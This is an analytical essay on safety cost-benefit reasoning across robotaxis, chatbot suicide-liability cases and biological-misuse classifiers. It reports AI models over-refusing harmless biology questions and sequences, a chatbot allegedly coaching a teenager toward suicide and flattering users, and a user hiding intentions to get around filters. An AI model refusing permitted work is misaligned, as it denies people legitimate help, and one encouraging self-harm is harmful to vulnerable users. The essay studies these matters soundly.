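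In *Rise of the machines*, a study from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American insurers fund, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) counted only crashes that a reasonable person would report to the police. Over about 50 million driverless miles between 2021 and 2024, Waymo had 1.28 such crashes per million miles, 68 percent fewer than the 4.06 for human drivers, according to Smart Cities Dive. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) puts the reduction at 76 percent in Phoenix but only 35 percent in San Francisco, and reports a rate 4 percent higher than the human one in Austin, where the sample was small. Waymo claims 90 percent fewer injury crashes in San Francisco. The two San Francisco figures cover different years and kinds of crash, but the gap between them is wide enough to be a reason not to rely on any single percentage.

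Most of the remaining crashes seem to start with somebody else's mistake. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* reviewed 78 crashes between August 2025 and March 2026 that caused an injury or set off an airbag. In 48 of them, another vehicle hit the Waymo from behind. Waymo's own errors were mostly overcautious ones, such as stopping in the right lane of a freeway just past an entrance ramp. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) examined federal reports from all operators and found that in the more serious rear-end crashes, driverless cars were struck about eight times as often as they struck another vehicle. For human drivers, the two are equally common.

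### What the critics dispute

In *We Still Don’t Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers*, Zipper (2026) collected the main objections. Phil Koopman, an emeritus engineering professor at Carnegie Mellon, pointed out that around half of Waymo's California mileage is driven with no passenger, so nobody in the car can be injured. Jang confirmed the effect, finding that about half of driverless crashes involved an empty car and that this explained about 42 percent of the gap in how often driverless and human crashes injure someone. But airbags deploy whether or not anyone is on board, and airbag crashes are also down by 82 percent.

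Empty miles matter more when the comparison is per trip. If a robotaxi drives one empty mile for every mile with a passenger, each passenger mile carries the crash risk of two. The reduction in injury crashes relative to people driving themselves then falls from 82 percent to about 64 percent.

Henry Liu, an engineering professor at the University of Michigan, objected that Waymo drives mostly on slow urban streets. The Argument's *We absolutely do know that Waymos are safer than human drivers* replied that San Francisco's streets are more dangerous per mile than the national average, and Waymo's benchmark is local anyway. Missy Cummings of George Mason University wants to know how much of the record is due to remote staff who help cars in difficulty. The answer matters more for whether the service can grow safely than for whether it has been safe so far.

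Koopman's complaint that a new software version could be much worse than the last is harder to answer. He thinks companies should "reset the odometer" after major updates. In December 2025 Waymo issued a recall because its cars were driving past stopped school buses. The overall percentages have barely changed in the past year, which is reassuring about the updates so far but provides little evidence about the next one.

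Cheap and pleasant robotaxis may also increase the total amount of driving. At Waymo's injury rates, each robotaxi mile that replaces a human-driven mile removes 82 percent of that mile's expected injury crashes, while each additional mile adds 18 percent of what a human-driven mile would. New miles would have to outnumber replaced ones by more than four to one before injuries rose. Trains are safer than either kind of car, so a passenger who takes a robotaxi instead of a train faces more risk.

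### Whether the mileage supports a claim about deaths

NHTSA estimates that 36,640 people died on US roads in 2025, or 1.10 per 100 million miles. At that rate, 271 million miles would produce only about three deaths. Koopman, in *Perspective on Waymo's Safety Progress*, calculated how far a fleet would have to drive with no deaths at all to show, with 95 percent confidence, that it was at least as safe as human drivers. If deaths occur at random at a rate *r* per mile, the chance of none in *m* miles is

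Pr(no deaths) = e^(−rm)

This falls to 5 percent when *rm* is about 3. The fleet must therefore drive 300 million miles at a rate of one death per 100 million miles, or 272 million at the 2025 rate, which is almost exactly the distance Waymo had covered by June.

However, The Argument describes two deaths by January 2026 in crashes that involved a Waymo. In one, a speeding driver ran into a line of stopped vehicles that included a Waymo, and a passenger in another car died. In the other, a motorcyclist hit the back of a Waymo, and a different car then struck and killed the rider. A third death came in August 2026, after the published data end, when a car in Dallas hit a man and threw him against a Waymo in the opposite lane, according to CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (2026).

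How to count these cases is disputed. Matthew Raifman, a Berkeley researcher whom Zipper quotes, divided the 127 million miles Waymo had then driven by its two fatal crashes. The result, one per 63.5 million miles, is worse than the human rate of one death every 80 million miles, but the two rates are mistakenly compared because they use different units. When two cars collide and one person dies, the national statistics record one death over the mileage of both cars, whereas Raifman's method counts the whole death against the Waymo's mileage alone. The fair comparison is with The Argument's estimate that a human-driven vehicle is involved in a fatal crash once every 56 million miles.

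On that basis human drivers would have had nearly five involvements in 271 million miles. Even if Waymo had only the two, a fleet no safer than human drivers would do as well about 14 percent of the time, too often to rule out luck. If the Dallas death is the third and there are no more, Waymo would reach the 95 percent standard at roughly 430 million miles. Waymo (2026) reported 220 million miles to the end of March, so the fleet is adding about 50 million a quarter and could reach that total in 2027. Koopman thinks a clear comparison needs about 2 billion miles, which is eight years away at the present pace and under three if mileage doubles every year.

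Waymo accepts that it has too few miles to support a claim about deaths alone, but the indirect evidence is stronger. Its fleet has 95 percent fewer serious crashes and 93 percent fewer injured pedestrians, so it very probably kills fewer people too, unless its remaining crashes are unusually deadly, and there is no sign of that. Nessen (2026) covered a report that Waymo had more serious crashes per mile than New York's for-hire cars, but the researchers later retracted the analysis because of discrepancies in the city's data.

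### A price per mile

With a death rate and a VSL, an analyst can put a price on the risk of driving one mile:

Price per mile = deaths per mile × VSL = (1.10 ÷ 100 million) × $14.2 million = 15.6 cents

The 2024 inputs, about 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles and $13.7 million, gave 16.4 cents per mile. More recent death rates give similar results. NHTSA's *Traffic Safety Facts Crash Stats* (2026) estimates a rate of 0.99 for the first quarter of 2026, which implies 14.1 cents, though winter rates tend to be low. The National Safety Council's *Preliminary Semiannual Estimates*, which use a broader definition of a traffic death, put the rate for the first half of the year at 1.12, which implies 15.9 cents.

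Halving the risk of an average human-driven car is therefore worth 7.8 cents a mile. Suppose an extra sensor would do this and costs a hypothetical $5,000, including installation and upkeep, over a robotaxi's hypothetical life of 300,000 miles. The sensor would cost 1.7 cents a mile, so it is clearly worth buying. Companies disagree about which sensors to use. Tesla relies on cameras, while Waymo adds radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses.

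The same sensor is worth less on a car that is already safer. If a robotaxi has 80 percent fewer deaths per mile than human drivers, the remaining risk is valued at 3.1 cents a mile, and halving it is worth about 1.6 cents. The sensor costs slightly more than that, so under marginal balancing the operator should not buy it. Under ALARP the operator would still have to buy it, because the cost is far from grossly disproportionate to the benefit.

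That calculation leaves out people who are injured but survive. Blincoe and colleagues (2023), in a study for NHTSA, put the total harm from US crashes in 2019 at about $1.37 trillion, including injuries, damage and lost quality of life. This is about 42 cents for each mile Americans drove that year. An 80 percent reduction leaves 8.4 cents, so a sensor that halved the remaining harm would be worth 4.2 cents a mile, well above its cost. However, nearly half of Waymo's remaining injury crashes are rear-end collisions, usually with someone else driving into the Waymo, and a better view of the road may not prevent many of these. If the sensor prevented half of the other crashes and none of the rear-end ones, its value would fall to about 2.2 cents, just above its cost. For a car this safe, whether another safeguard is worth its cost depends less on the VSL than on which crashes it would prevent.

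### The cost of waiting

An operator can use marginal balancing to decide which sensors to buy, but a regulator can't use it to decide when to allow the cars on the road. In *The Enemy of Good*, a RAND Corporation report, Kalra and Groves (2017) compared allowing self-driving cars once they are 10 percent safer than the average human driver with waiting until they are 75 or 90 percent safer. They ran many scenarios with different assumptions about how fast the cars would improve, how quickly people would adopt them and how human driving would change. Allowing the cars earlier saved more lives in nearly all scenarios in the short term and in all of them in the long term. The difference was often hundreds of thousands of lives and sometimes more than half a million.

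Self-driving cars that are only slightly safer than human drivers would save some lives while a stricter regulator was still waiting, and the miles they drive would help developers improve them. As an illustration with invented adoption figures, if self-driving cars drove a tenth of all US miles, they would prevent about 370 deaths a year if they were 10 percent safer than human drivers and about 2,900 if they were 80 percent safer. Waiting five years for the safer cars would then lead to about 1,800 additional deaths, and more if the early cars would have sped up the improvement.

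The weak point of Kalra and Groves's analysis is that it treats adoption as an input, so crashes in their scenarios do not turn the public against the technology. In the simple version, a backlash to early crashes that kept the better cars off the road for an extra seven or eight months would cancel the whole benefit of starting early.

In October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian, who landed under a robotaxi run by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The robotaxi then dragged her about 20 feet while pulling over. California regulators concluded that Cruise had not been fully truthful about the crash, and GM closed the company in December 2024. The dishonesty probably did Cruise as much damage as the crash. The backlash also didn't spread far, since Waymo kept expanding in the same city.

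Waymo's history has not really tested the RAND argument either. Its cars have a record closer to the 75 percent standard than to the 10 percent one, and the small size of the fleet now limits how many lives they save. So far they have driven less than a hundredth of one percent of the distance Americans drive in a year. At the national death rate, even a perfect fleet would have prevented only about three deaths over that distance.

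A 10 percent rule would also be hard to enforce. To detect a 10 percent improvement in deaths with 95 percent confidence, a regulator would need roughly 25 billion miles of driving. About 70 million miles would be enough for injury crashes, which are much more common, but the cars would first have to drive those miles, with or without a human ready to take over. Waymo, which has an obvious interest in the conclusion, cites the RAND study to explain why it does not wait for perfect technology.

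### How safe people want the cars to be

Surveys suggest that the public would reject the 10 percent rule. In *How Safe Is Safe Enough for Self-Driving Vehicles?*, Peng Liu and colleagues (2019) asked 499 people in China whether they would accept the risk of human-driven and self-driving vehicles with various death rates. A self-driving vehicle had to be four to five times as safe to be equally accepted, or cause 75 to 80 percent fewer deaths. In *How safe is safe enough?*, Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2021) ran three preregistered studies with 4,566 participants and found that many would not adopt self-driving cars unless they met extremely high safety standards. Attempts to change their minds had little effect.

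Shariff and colleagues blame two biases. People distrust algorithms, even ones that outperform humans, and most drivers think they are better than average. In a 1981 study by Ola Svenson, 93 percent of American students rated themselves as more skilful than the median driver in their group. People who think they drive better than average will see little use in a car that is only somewhat better than the average driver. Slotkin (2026), in *Why We Demand Perfect Machines Yet Tolerate Human Carnage*, argues that overconfidence is the main reason for what he considers a deadly double standard.

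Control is another explanation. The engineer Chauncey Starr estimated in 1969 that people accept risks about a thousand times greater from activities they choose than from ones imposed on them, and a passenger in a robotaxi has given up control of the car. Blame also matters. *Public Perception and Autonomous Vehicle Liability* (De Freitas and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments in which participants judged crashes where the self-driving car was not at fault. They still held its maker more liable than a human driver in the same position, because they found it easier to imagine what the car might have done differently.

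Part of the demand is reasonable, though, because the average that Waymo beats includes drunk, exhausted and reckless drivers, who cause a large share of deaths. A sober and attentive driver who switched to a car 10 percent safer than that average could well be taking on more risk. Survey respondents can also ask for a fivefold improvement without having to pay for it or wait for it. Zipper notes that many people in San Francisco pay more for a Waymo than for a ride with a human driver. Waymo's 82 percent reduction in injury crashes already slightly exceeds the reduction in deaths that Liu's respondents wanted, yet only 13 percent of US drivers surveyed by the American Automobile Association in 2025 said they would trust a self-driving vehicle.

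### The careful and competent driver

British law sets a stricter standard than the average driver. The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to publish safety principles that aim for self-driving vehicles to be at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers". This wording resembles the test for careless driving, which means driving below the standard of a competent and careful driver. The principles must also aim to make roads safer overall than they would be without the vehicles. In 2025, the government planned to bring the whole Act into force in the second half of 2027.

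Nobody records how many miles careful and competent people drive, so nobody can calculate their crash rate as Waymo does for the average driver. Waymo can't calculate a crash rate for its own model driver either, one who is unimpaired and always watching the road, so it uses that model in simulated crashes instead. A regulator can still apply the British standard to particular situations by asking what a careful and competent driver would have done. In January 2026 a Waymo in Santa Monica hit a child near a school at drop-off time. The company said the car had braked from 17 to 6 miles an hour, faster than a human could have. A careful driver might have been going more slowly before braking, but an average over 271 million miles can't show whether that is so.

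Koopman expects the public to judge robotaxis one incident at a time, whatever the overall statistics show. GHSA, the association of state highway safety offices, takes the opposite view in its statement *New IIHS research finds Waymo driverless vehicles crash less often*, complaining that people expect flawless machines while accepting the deaths that human drivers cause. Both have a point, because individual incidents and overall statistics provide different information about safety.

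Suppose a city switches to driverless cars and its road deaths fall from ten a year to two. The two who die may not be among the ten who would have died before. One could be a pedestrian whom any attentive driver would have seen, and who never used a robotaxi or gained anything from the change. A VSL calculation correctly counts eight lives saved, but it treats the deaths as interchangeable and does not address what the company owes that pedestrian's family. If the company responded to the family by citing its average safety record, it would also invite the kind of anger that Ford faced over the Pinto, a 1970s car with a vulnerable fuel tank.

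Waymo's figures show little sign that any broad group has become worse off. Injuries to pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists have all fallen by more than 80 percent, and the smallest improvement is in rear-end crashes. Someone still has to pay for the harm that remains. In Britain, the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018 requires the insurer to compensate the victim when an insured car causes a crash while driving itself. The insurer can then try to recover the money from the manufacturer. Victims and their families do not first have to prove that the software was defective.

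## Chatbots, users at risk of suicide and the negligence formula

The United States has no equivalent for chatbots of Britain's insurance rule for self-driving cars, so someone who says a chatbot harmed them usually has to show that its maker was careless or that the product was defective. Either claim may require a court to compare the harm with the cost of preventing it.

### The Hand formula and the risk-utility test

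Judge Learned Hand set out the best-known version of this comparison in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947). In January 1944 a barge called the *Anna C* broke loose in New York Harbor, struck a tanker and sank with its cargo of flour. The man in charge of the barge had been ashore for 21 hours. Had he been aboard, he could have called for help from nearby tugs, which had pumps. To decide whether the barge's owner was partly to blame, Hand compared the burden of a precaution (*B*) with the probability of an accident (*P*) times the loss it would cause (*L*). Leaving out the precaution is negligent if

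B < P × L

He concluded that the owner should have kept someone aboard during working hours.

Economists usually read *P* as the amount by which the precaution lowers the probability of loss, so the formula compares the marginal cost of a precaution with the expected loss it avoids. If a $100 lock cuts the chance of a $50,000 loss from 1 percent to half a percent, it avoids $250 of expected loss, so leaving it off is negligent. Unlike under ALARP, there is no disproportion factor and the injured person bears the burden of proof.

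A company can't defend itself just by showing that its competitors are equally careless. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) cites a 1932 case, also decided by Hand, about a tugboat without a working radio receiver. Most tugs had none, but the court weighed the price of a radio against the lost cargo and found it unreasonable not to have one. Judges rarely put numbers into the formula, though, and usually tell juries only to ask what a reasonably careful person would have done.

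Courts often apply the risk-utility test to claims of defective design. Under the American Law Institute's 1998 version, a design is defective if a reasonable alternative would have reduced the foreseeable risks and its omission makes the product not reasonably safe. The court also considers the alternative's disadvantages, including any loss of usefulness, so over-refusal would count against a stricter chatbot as an alternative design.

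States apply the test differently. In California, once the injured person shows that the design caused the harm, the manufacturer must prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. The burden of proof therefore falls on the manufacturer, as it would under ALARP. The injured person can also win by showing that the product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect. Florida's Supreme Court favoured this consumer test in 2015 and declined to require proof of an alternative design.

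### Garcia v. Character Technologies

Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies in federal court in Florida in October 2024. The company runs Character.AI, a service on which users talk to chatbots that play characters. Garcia's 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, had died by suicide that February after months of conversations with its chatbots. She alleged that the company had designed the characters to seem like real people and offered them to children without adequate protections or warnings.

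Some of the missing safeguards would have been cheap, such as a message pointing to a crisis line whenever a user mentions self-harm. The company announced such a message around the time Garcia sued. In November 2025 it went much further and barred under-18s from open-ended chats, which removed the product's main function for those users.

The company argued in court that the First Amendment protected its chatbots' output as speech. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let most of the claims proceed. She declined at that stage to treat the output as protected speech, and she accepted that the app was a product for claims about its design, though not for claims about the ideas expressed in it. In January 2026 Character Technologies and its co-defendant Google agreed to settle with Garcia and several other families, so no jury decided whether the safeguards would have been worth their cost.

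### Raine v. OpenAI

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025. His parents sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, that August, alleging that ChatGPT had coached him towards his death. Their *First Amended Complaint* makes design-defect and failure-to-warn claims both in negligence and in strict liability, which does not require proof of carelessness. A court could therefore apply both of the tests above to the same facts.

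Much of the complaint concerns safeguards that OpenAI allegedly had but did not use. According to the law firm Tyson & Mendes, the complaint alleges that OpenAI's moderation system flagged 377 of Adam's messages for self-harm, some with over 90 percent confidence, yet the company never ended the conversation or told his parents. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) reports the further allegation that OpenAI blocked requests for copyrighted material but chose not to block conversations about self-harm. The Raines want age verification, parental consent and controls for minors, and an automatic end to conversations about methods of suicide or self-harm (Los Angeles Times, 2025). They also allege that Altman brought forward the release of GPT-4o, the model in the case, to compete with Google, leaving too little time for safety tests.

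If these allegations are true, the precaution would have cost little to engineer, since the detector was already running and the blocking tool already existed. But *B* also includes any harm the precaution does to users. Suddenly ending a conversation with someone in distress may cut off the only help they have sought, a much greater loss than being wrongly refused a song lyric. The copyright comparison shows that blocking was feasible, but the Raines would still have to answer the argument that it could do harm.

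OpenAI replied in November 2025 that Adam's death "was not caused by ChatGPT". It claimed that the chatbot directed him to seek help more than 100 times, and that he described suicidal thoughts that began several years before he used it (Carrier Management, 2025). OpenAI also argued that he broke its terms of use and hid his intentions to get around its filters, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI rejects ChatGPT's blame for teen's suicide*. The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, accuses the company of releasing GPT-4o despite concerns about its safety and its tendency to flatter users.

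The hundred referrals help OpenAI less than they seem to. They are evidence that one safeguard was working as designed, but also that it was not enough for this user. Under marginal balancing, the test is whether a different measure, such as bringing in a person, would have been worth adding after the first few dozen referrals.

In February 2026 a judge combined the Raines' case with 11 others and paused them all until a trial judge was assigned. According to San Francisco Superior Court's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), OpenAI supported the move and the Raines opposed it. Lawyers for other families had asked for the combination, and in their petition they attack features that made ChatGPT popular, including its memory of personal details, its display of human-like empathy and its readiness to agree with users. The alternative design would be a chatbot that is less warm and remembers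 less, which would be worse for every user who likes the present one.

Judge Ethan Schulman approved a team of lead lawyers for the plaintiffs in August, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026). The families were still litigating at the start of December, when KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* (2026) described them as learning whether the law could hold the company responsible.

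Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, count four further private suits in October that the plaintiffs' lawyers expect to join the San Francisco proceeding. Eight state attorneys general sued separately in the same week; Florida had sued in June. The eight mainly allege that OpenAI made unfounded claims about the safety of its products. A developer could pass the Hand test and still lose a case like that if it told parents that its product was safer than it was.

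### OpenAI's figures on users in crisis

*Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) contains OpenAI's first published estimate of how many users are at risk. In a given week, about 0.15 percent of active users have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, and about 0.05 percent of messages contain explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts or intent. The Australian Psychological Society calculated that the first figure represents about 1.2 million people, since ChatGPT then had more than 800 million weekly users.

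To produce these numbers, the company wrote detailed guides to what such conversations look like, asked outside clinicians to review its definitions, and estimated from real traffic how often the signs appear. It calls the results initial and says they may change materially. It acknowledges that a detector that catches a useful share of dangerous conversations will also flag some harmless ones, but it does not say how often its detector flags harmless conversations or misses dangerous ones. Because the signal is so rare, even a small error rate matters. If the detector wrongly flagged 1 user in 1,000 and OpenAI made no correction, false alarms would account for two-thirds of the 0.15 percent. On the other hand, the estimate leaves out anyone who hides their intentions from the chatbot.

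OpenAI has added safeguards since the Raines sued. Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025) describes plans to send conversations that show acute distress to slower reasoning models, which follow safety rules more consistently, and to let users name trusted contacts. That September, the company launched parental controls that can alert parents if staff reviewing a flagged conversation see signs of acute distress. By the end of October, it had also expanded access to crisis hotlines and added reminders to take breaks in long sessions.

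OpenAI estimates that an updated version of GPT-5 reduced unsatisfactory responses in conversations about suicide and self-harm by 65 percent in real traffic. Clinicians who compared the new model with GPT-4o on 630 difficult responses found 52 percent fewer undesired answers from the new model. The clinicians agreed with one another only 71 to 77 percent of the time, so the standard for a good answer is somewhat uncertain. OpenAI also reports over 95 percent reliability in long conversations, where earlier models had struggled.

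Outside research also suggests that obvious cases are easier for chatbots to handle. Ryan McBain and colleagues asked three chatbots 30 questions about suicide. The chatbots regularly refused to answer the six most dangerous questions but responded less consistently when high-risk questions were slightly more indirect (Fortune, 2025).

American courts generally don't let plaintiffs use later safety improvements to prove negligence, because that would discourage companies from making them. But California allows such evidence in strict-liability cases, so the Raines could cite the new model to show that a safer design was possible.

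### The break-even point for a crisis safeguard

None of OpenAI's figures measure deaths, which a Hand calculation needs, but it is possible to work out how many deaths a safeguard would have to prevent to justify its cost. Suppose that a chatbot with 800 million weekly users pauses a conversation when it detects suicidal planning and passes it to a trained person, who can connect the user to a crisis line. The example uses OpenAI's 0.15 percent as the true share of users at risk and the US Department of Transportation's VSL of $14.2 million. All the other inputs are assumptions:

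- Each review by a trained person costs $5.
- Each false alarm costs the user $10 in lost time, help and privacy.
- Without the safeguard, 1 in 4,000 of the correctly flagged users would die within the week.

The last assumption is loosely based on American figures of about 49,000 suicides a year and around 4 million adults who report having made a plan. The break-even point is then

Break-even effectiveness = cost per million flags ÷ (VSL × deaths expected per million flags)

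The developer can set the detector to flag any sign of risk, or only repeated signs at high confidence.

| | Any sign of risk | Repeated, high-confidence signs |
|---|---|---|
| At-risk users caught (assumed) | 80% | 30% |
| Other users wrongly flagged (assumed) | 0.5% | 0.02% |
| Users flagged per week | 4.95 million | 0.52 million |
| False alarms per week | 3.99 million | 0.16 million |
| Cost per million flags | $13.1 million | $8.1 million |
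| Deaths expected per million flags without the safeguard | 48 | 173 |
| Deaths it must prevent per million flags | 0.92 | 0.57 |
| Break-even effectiveness | 1.9% | 0.3% |

With the sensitive setting, four out of five flags are false alarms, but the safeguard is still worth its cost if it prevents about one death per million flags, or 1.9 percent of the deaths that would otherwise occur among flagged users. With HSE's lower value for preventing a death, the break-even point rises to about 9 percent.

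A developer that already escalates the high-confidence cases should consider only what the extra 4.4 million flags would add. Escalating those flags would have to be 2.8 percent effective to break even, nearly nine times the effectiveness required for the high-confidence ones. It would also raise the total cost from about $4 million a week to $65 million. The Raines allege that 377 of one user's messages were flagged, some at over 90 percent confidence. That would put the case in the cheaper, high-confidence column, where the argument for stepping in is much stronger.

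Human help can plausibly do better than 2 percent. Barbara Stanley and colleagues (2018) found that emergency patients who received a written safety plan and follow-up calls had about 45 percent fewer suicidal behaviours over six months than patients who received usual care. But those patients had already reached a hospital, and many chatbot users would decline a counsellor. A developer that wrote the calculation down would also take a legal risk, since juries have awarded punitive damages against companies that put a price on deaths.

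### Proving that the chatbot made a difference

Many people who use such a popular chatbot will die by suicide whatever the chatbot does. The World Health Organization estimates that about 727,000 people worldwide died by suicide in 2021. At the world average rate, about 1,400 people in a population of 800 million would die by suicide each week. A death that follows a conversation about suicide is therefore weak evidence that the conversation caused it, although the content of a particular chat log may be much stronger evidence.

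A randomised trial could in principle measure a safeguard's effect, but small effects would be very hard to detect. On the example's assumptions, a trial of the sensitive setting would need roughly 77,000 deaths to detect a 2 percent reduction reliably. Observing that many would take more than six years, even if the developer enrolled every correctly flagged user and learned of every death. The trial could detect a 20 percent reduction in about three weeks. A developer could discover fairly quickly that a safeguard works very well, but might never learn whether one near the break-even point works at all. The developer would also have to justify withholding the safeguard from half of the people at risk.

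Causation is a further difficulty, because to win damages a family usually has to show that the death would probably not have happened without the company's fault. In the example, a safeguard that would have prevented 10 percent of deaths was well worth buying, but there is a 90 percent chance that it would not have saved any particular person who died. The company could therefore be negligent under Hand's formula and still win every case. The Raines avoid part of this problem by alleging that ChatGPT actively encouraged Adam, which is a stronger claim than that it failed to save him.

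### False alarms and the help a chatbot gives

OpenAI has not published a false-alarm rate, so the best evidence comes from software that American schools use to monitor pupils' accounts. The Associated Press reported in 2025 that one such program, Gaggle, had raised over 1,200 alerts in ten months in Lawrence, Kansas. School officials judged almost two-thirds of them to be non-issues, including more than 200 set off by homework. A chatbot with hundreds of millions of adult users, many of them writing fiction or worrying about a friend, could easily have a higher false-alarm rate.

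The $10 cost of a false alarm is the least certain number in the example. It may be about right for an unwanted message and a few lost minutes. It is far too low if a stranger reads an intimate conversation, or if a teenager's parents learn from an alert something the teenager had good reason to hide. If a false alarm cost $200, the safeguard would have to prevent 24 percent of deaths at the sensitive setting, but under 3 percent at the high-confidence one. The more intrusive the response, the more certain the developer should be before using it. A sensible design would offer a crisis line on weak signs of risk and reserve alerts to other people for strong ones.

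Users may also hide their thoughts from the chatbot, which would make the detector less useful and deprive them of any benefit from the conversation. There is some evidence of such a benefit. Bethanie Maples and colleagues (2024) surveyed 1,006 students who used the companion chatbot Replika, and 3 percent said it had stopped them from thinking about suicide. The study had no control group, and people who disliked the chatbot or came to harm were less likely to be in the sample, so it can't show how many deaths Replika prevented, if any.

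Even a small benefit of this kind would change the calculation. If ordinary conversation with the chatbot prevents 3 percent of deaths among the flagged users, a safeguard that interrupts it must prevent about 5 percent to break even at the sensitive setting. Ending the conversation automatically, as the Raines propose for talk of methods, saves the $5 review but offers no human help. It may well save lives by denying users dangerous information, but it could also lead to deaths if it cut off someone who was only asking for support. Refusing the information while continuing to talk would avoid much of that loss.

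Lawsuits may push developers to have chatbots end the conversation anyway. A family can show a jury anything harmful a chatbot wrote, because the chat log preserves it. When a chatbot ends the conversation and the person later dies, the log contains only a refusal and perhaps a hotline number, so the company looks careful even if continuing would have been safer.

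## What safeguards against biological misuse cost and what they buy

OpenAI has not published how often its suicide-risk detector raises a false alarm, so the cost of that safeguard is partly a guess. Anthropic has published cost figures for the filters that stop its Claude models from helping people make biological, chemical, radiological or nuclear weapons. For biological weapons, forecasters have also estimated how much risk such safeguards might remove, so the costs can be compared with the benefits.

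### Computing and refusals

Anthropic calls its filters constitutional classifiers. A classifier is an additional AI model that scores how likely a conversation is to be harmful. The "constitution" is a list of rules about what to allow, such as explaining school chemistry, and what to block, such as obtaining restricted chemicals. Anthropic has a language model write many examples of each kind and trains the classifier on them.

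Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) tested the first version of the classifiers in *Constitutional Classifiers*. Claude refused over 95 percent of attempts to get around its safety training with the classifiers, compared with 14 percent without them. The classifiers added 23.7 percent to the computing cost of running the model and raised refusals of ordinary queries by 0.38 percentage points. That rise, measured in a random sample of 5,000 conversations, was not statistically significant, according to Anthropic's announcement, also titled *Constitutional Classifiers*.

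*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) compared four designs and reduced the compute needed by filtering in two stages. First, a check called a probe, which takes very little compute, reads signals that Claude already produces while writing an answer. The probe passes about 5.5 percent of traffic to a larger classifier that takes more compute.

| Design | Computing overhead, relative to the previous generation | Real queries refused | Serious weaknesses found per 1,000 test queries |
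|---|---|---|---|
| Previous generation | 100% | 0.073% | 0.019 |
| One large classifier | 150% | 0.038% | 0.009 |
| Two classifiers in sequence | 27.8% | 0.036% | 0.009 |
| Probe, then classifier | 3.5% | 0.050% | 0.005 |

Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that its last design needs roughly 1 percent extra computing and cuts refusals by 87 percent, from 0.38 percent to 0.05 percent. The saving in computing is well supported, since 3.5 percent of 23.7 percent is about 0.8 percent. The fall in refusals is less impressive, because the previous generation's rate was already down to 0.073 percent when Cunningham and colleagues measured it. The improvement in security is uncertain. Testers found one serious weakness in about 198,000 queries, compared with the 3.7 expected at the old rate, but a system no better than the old one would show one or none about 12 percent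 of the time.

Google DeepMind's *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes the same kind of sequence, in which a probe that needs little compute runs before a model that needs more. Cunningham and colleagues report that OpenAI also runs a fast topic filter before a slower check. Low computing costs are therefore probably not unique to Anthropic.

### Who gets refused

Most users never ask about biology, so the refusal rate for those who do could be much higher than the average of 0.05 percent. If one query in 200 came from working biologists and chemists and all the refusals went to them, the model would refuse 10 percent of their queries.

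The News International's *Why Anthropic's Mythos-class Claude Fable 5 refuses to answer basic biology questions* (2026) reported that the model's filters blocked basic biology questions when it came out in June 2026. According to Constantin's *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), Anthropic cut the model's biology blocks by about 85 percent two months later to reduce false alarms, but still barred virology and toxicology.

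Models from the same company can refuse harmless biological sequences at very different rates. In *BioFirewall* (2026), Claude Sonnet 5 refused to engage with 83 percent of toxins and 38 percent of harmless sequences, while Claude Opus 4.8 refused 76 percent of toxins and 7 percent of harmless sequences. Sonnet 5's slightly higher refusal rate for toxins could be due to chance. Even if the difference is real, when one sequence in 1,000 is a toxin, Sonnet 5 refuses nearly 5,000 more harmless sequences than Opus 4.8 for each additional toxin it refuses.

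How much a wrong refusal hinders a scientist depends on whether they can get an answer elsewhere. *Asking open models about molecular biology* (bede.im, 2026) describes a test in which Opus 5.5 refused a question about preparing patient samples for genetic analysis. Four open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, answered it. A molecular biologist gave the best of them 85 percent, compared with 75 percent for Anthropic's earlier Opus 5, and one of the top-scoring answers cost five cents. The refusal therefore hindered this researcher very little. It would be a bigger obstacle for scientists whose employers allow only one company's products.

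### What experts expect safeguards to prevent

The estimate of the safeguards' benefits starts from *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, the Forecasting Research Institute's 2025 study of how large language models (LLMs) might change the risk of an epidemic. The institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity, and 22 generalists with strong forecasting records, to estimate the chance that humans would cause an epidemic killing more than 100,000 people in 2028. More than half of the experts had worked in both biosecurity and laboratory biology.

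The median expert put the risk at 0.3 percent a year. It rose to 1.5 percent if AI could match a top team of virologists at troubleshooting experiments, and to 1.25 percent if AI let half of non-experts make influenza virus. It fell back to 0.4 percent if AI companies protected their models against misuse and the law required DNA suppliers to screen customers and orders. The AI safeguards the institute describes include a rule that the most capable models stay closed, meaning that their developers do not publish them for download.

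Most participants expected AI to match the virologists only after 2030. The institute and the non-profit SecureBio found that OpenAI's o3 model had already done so by April 2025.

### From a capability test to expected deaths

Experts in that study went straight from a test result to a probability. Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, breaks the step into parts, so that a critic can see which one to dispute. He considers only "lone wolf" attackers, meaning individuals or very small groups who might engineer a virus, and multiplies six quantities:

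Expected deaths per year = number of people × share able to make a virus × share who overcome the other obstacles × share who would try that year × chance of an epidemic × deaths per epidemic

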